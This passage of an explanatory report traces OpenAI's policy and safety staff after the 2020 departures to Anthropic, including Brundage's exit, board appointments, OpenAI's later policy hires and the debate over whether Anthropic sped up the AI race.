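Some of the new money is supposed to serve the company's public purpose. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for projects such as helping workers who lose out because of AI (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic owns the fund but has promised not to spend the shares on lobbying or political donations.

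### Did the new company speed up the race?

Critics say that by founding a second leading AI company, the group worsened the competition it considered dangerous. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split for a race-like dynamic between OpenAI and Anthropic. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI.

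The founders reply, for example in their 2022 account of the "scaling plus safety" bet, that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes a similar case, arguing that the best safety techniques would come from studying real systems. This is a good reason to train large models, but it does not explain why a safety laboratory should sell them. The company's argument for selling them, which it calls a "race to the top," is that if a careful company succeeds commercially, its competitors will have to become more careful too.

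It is hard to know how AI would have developed without the split. OpenAI had already published its work on GPT-3, so other companies would probably have built similar models anyway. OpenAI lost many of the people who had made GPT-3, which may have slowed it down for a while. But Anthropic has since become a strong competitor, and by its own account its models are starting to accelerate AI development.

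Two events in 2026 partly support the idea of a race to the top. In February, the US government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI took over the business, but Claude rose to first place in the app rankings as some users left ChatGPT in protest, according to d'Ancona, who is otherwise very critical of Anthropic. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model might find and exploit security flaws, a decision that resembles OpenAI's caution over GPT-2.

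Other evidence suggests that competition has made Anthropic less cautious. In 2023 the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe, but it dropped the firm commitment in a later version of its policy, according to the pseudonymous writer Sleepy in *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, defended the change by saying that stopping training would not help. If he meant that competitors would carry on, Anthropic was facing the same collective action problem that Askell had described before she joined the company.

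## What happened to policy work at OpenAI afterwards?

After the departures, OpenAI split the policy team's work into research and public policy. Miles Brundage led policy research until October 2024, when he resigned and OpenAI broke up his team. OpenAI gave the public policy work to people with careers in government and politics, starting with Anna Makanju in 2021. It was still adding public policy staff in late 2026.

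### Murati's new role

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure and a reorganization. Mira Murati, who had helped lead the launch of the API, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. OpenAI said it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely, and Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role."

The company did not say what would happen to the policy team, or who would replace Daniela Amodei as the executive over safety and policy. Murati was now responsible both for getting products to customers and for judging whether they were safe. This could have helped the policy team, which advised on releases, because advisers who worked with her could raise problems while engineers were still building. It could also have hurt the team, because Murati could now settle disputes between product and safety staff herself,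 when previously they could have gone to Altman as disagreements between two executives.

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that she did end up in that position and often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. There seems to be no published inside account of how the policy team fared under her in 2021.

### One team becomes two

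Jack Clark had handled both policy research and public policy. The research side went to Brundage, who had joined in 2018 as a research scientist on the policy team. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage says he became head of policy research and later senior adviser for AGI readiness, but he doesn't say when. He also says he managed dozens of people at the company, so OpenAI kept funding this kind of work.

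It is less clear who dealt with governments right after Clark left. The OECD's undated profile *Irene Solaiman* says that Solaiman, a policy researcher who had worked on GPT-2, "leads Public Policy at OpenAI." If the profile dates from early 2021, she took over that work. But it could also describe her work under Clark, because she was already a public policy manager in 2019, according to MDWiki's *Irene Solaiman*.

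Makanju became head of public policy about nine months after Clark resigned. BusinessDay dates this to September 2021, which fits the career history in Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*. She had been Russia director at the National Security Council and an adviser to Joe Biden when he was vice president, and then worked for SpaceX and Facebook. Meyer credits her with overseeing OpenAI's "initial outreach" to government officials, although Clark had testified to Congress before she joined. She later became vice president of global affairs and then of global impact.

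OpenAI added policy experience to its board in 2021. In May it appointed Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, saying that its goal required "expertise in public policy as well as technology" (OpenAI, 2021). In September it appointed Helen Toner, the director of strategy at CSET, the research center where Clark was a fellow. The company did not connect either appointment to the departures. It may have been replacing lost expertise, preparing for more attention from governments, or both.

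By the fall of 2021, public policy therefore had its own head, who came from outside the old team. Solaiman's title suggests that the team already had some specialists under Clark, so this division of work was not entirely new, but nobody with Clark's combination of jobs remained.

### Where the authors of the GPT-2 report went

The 2019 report by Solaiman and colleagues on GPT-2's staged release gives a rough measure of how many experienced people OpenAI kept. It lists nine authors from OpenAI, including both policy team members and technical researchers.

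| OpenAI author | End of 2021 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene Solaiman | Gone | Gone | Gone | Zillow, then Hugging Face |
| Miles Brundage | At OpenAI | At OpenAI | Gone | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute |
| Jack Clark | Gone | Gone | Gone | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Gone | Gone | Gone | Anthropic |
| Gretchen Krueger | At OpenAI | At OpenAI | Gone | Unclear |
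| Jeff Wu, Alec Radford | At OpenAI | At OpenAI | Unclear | Still at OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Jong Wook Kim, Jasmine Wang | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The report lists its authors in descending order of contribution, and the first four were Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and Askell. By the end of 2021 only Brundage was still at OpenAI. Losing the other three in one year was a heavy loss, but only Clark and Askell left for Anthropic. Solaiman worked on AI policy at the property website Zillow for almost a year before joining Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in April 2022. She must have left OpenAI around the middle of 2021, and there is no sign that she left because of the split.

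Some of the people who stayed were neither junior nor about to leave. Krueger and Cullen O'Keefe both remained for more than three years after the split. O'Keefe left in April 2024 after more than four years on the governance team, according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*. Krueger resigned the next month over safety concerns, according to Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024). Most of the remaining policy staff from 2020 left that year in a second wave of departures.

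### What the remaining team produced

Brundage says his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release. He says they also led work on the company's first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and what its developer has done about them. In 2022 OpenAI published a post on lessons from the misuse of its language models, and in 2023 it published a system card for GPT-4. Brundage also lists influential research on the regulation of advanced AI, on AI agents, and on compute governance, which means governing AI through control over computer chips.

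He was describing his own achievements, but OpenAI did publish the system cards. Through these and the red teaming program, the remaining policy staff made the kind of outside testing tried on GPT-2 a regular part of product releases. By this measure, policy research influenced releases more after 2020 than before.

People familiar with the launch told Fortune that employees had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. OpenAI had spent nine months releasing GPT-2 in steps. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own computers and could change or withdraw it, while nobody could recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Even so, nine days left little time for anyone to find a problem and argue for a delay.

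### Brundage's resignation and the end of his team

Brundage announced on October 23, 2024, that he was leaving OpenAI. In his last role there, he had advised its executives and board on AGI readiness, which he defined as being ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for everyone's benefit. He concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready," and that the world was not ready either.

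He said he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write the company's rules, but for him they had "become too much." He also wanted to be less biased, because people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. And he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He could not say which reason mattered most.

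The complaint about publishing is awkward for OpenAI because Murati had promised in December 2020 that the company would keep publishing research on AI's impact "independent of our immediate product goals." OpenAI kept publishing, but by 2024 the person who had led much of that research felt he could do it better elsewhere.

Meyer suggests a more ordinary reason, though only as a guess. Brundage's job had once included safety testing and current questions of AI governance, but had shrunk to preparing for AGI. Some of his policy research had gone to Makanju and to Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative hired as vice president of global affairs. His economists were about to move to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist. People in Silicon Valley call this "getting layered," which happens when a growing company hires senior people above or beside its early employees, who then have less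 to do. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment.

Brundage had reasons to be tactful. Altman had commented on a draft of his post, and OpenAI had offered to support his next project with money, free use of its models and early access to new ones. He had not decided whether to accept. He is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* page.

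OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage left. Maginative's *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years* noted that the company had not said who would take over his responsibilities. The team's economists moved under Chatterji, and the rest of the staff moved to other teams. Obsolete's *End of an Era* called Brundage "one of the last of an old guard" of safety and governance staff.

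Some projects went to the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had created a month earlier to promote its mission. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, led the team. OpenAI disbanded it too in early 2026 and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which discloses that its writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic. Achiam became "chief futurist" in February but announced his resignation in July, according to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026).

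Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left after concluding that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there, according to a summary of WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. He described a growing tension between careful analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research, but this did not address his complaint about what the company was willing to publish.

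### Who does the work in late 2026?

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the old policy research team is now Strategic Futures, a small group under Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. Ball announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he would start on July 6, 2026, and report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The team covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. Like the old team, it advises both the company and the public, working on OpenAI's internal governance and on proposals for legislation.

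*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) launched the team's blog in August. Ball's central worry is that AI could let governments manage without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which they have always needed. The blog's posts generally give only their authors' views, and Ball took the job on the condition that he could write independently in a personal capacity, with exceptions such as lawsuits and confidential plans. These arrangements partly solve the problem Brundage described, but it is too early to know whether they will survive a serious disagreement with the company.

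Such work also happens outside Strategic Futures. According to 智东西, OpenAI has spent the past year bringing its research and policy staff closer together, and several technical researchers say they have taken part in policy work.

Lehane runs OpenAI's public policy work. Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, joined as vice president of global policy in January (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job*, 2026). In September OpenAI hired three more people to work on state policy (Curi, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, 2026). One had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, another had managed public policy for Meta, and the third was a cybersecurity specialist. Lehane's strategy is to persuade large states to adopt similar rules, which would then become a national standard without Congress. He calls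 this "reverse federalism." Curi writes that OpenAI has already influenced AI transparency laws in California and New York.

OpenAI's policy work also covers more subjects now. The agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June includes young users, education, jobs, deepfakes and energy, as well as the safety of advanced models. Clark's team had briefed officials on what AI could do, while Lehane's is trying to win arguments about what governments should allow OpenAI to build. Some of this work is openly political. In a memo about the 2028 election, Lehane compared support for a moratorium on data centers to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq, according to *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026).

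### Did the 2020 departures cause these changes?

There is a reasonable case that the departures weakened OpenAI's policy work. OpenAI lost its policy director and the executive above him in one month, and then two of the other people who mainly wrote its best-known policy report within about half a year. Clark had enough standing to block Altman's plan to give Kanye West early access to GPT-3. His successors may not have had as much, particularly once the executive who ran the products also became responsible for safety. If Clark had stayed, OpenAI might not have needed to hire a separate head of public policy in 2021.

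But OpenAI would have changed a great deal even without the split. It had started selling access to GPT-3 before anyone left. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made the company widely known, and lawmakers began to write rules for its products. A company in that position needs lobbyists and has commercial reasons to check what its researchers publish.

Anthropic also ended up with separate leaders for policy research and public policy, but about five years later than OpenAI. The departures may therefore have affected when OpenAI divided the work, but they are a poor explanation for why it did, since Anthropic gained the people who left and divided the work in the same way.

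The dates are also evidence against a simple decline in policy work after the split. After 2020, Brundage's teams did the work he is proudest of, and the AGI Readiness team closed almost four years after the split. More recent events could explain that closure better. The board fired Altman and took him back in November 2023. Meyer writes that by August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. Jan Leike, who had come to lead alignment research around the time the Anthropic group was leaving, said when he resigned that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products," and then joined Anthropic.

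The departures could still have mattered in ways that publications and job titles do not show. A policy team can publish a lot and still lose every argument about a release. Finding out whether that happened would require knowing what the team advised after 2020 and how often Murati or Altman overruled it. Brundage's farewell post does not cover this, and the people who left in 2020 were no longer there to see it.
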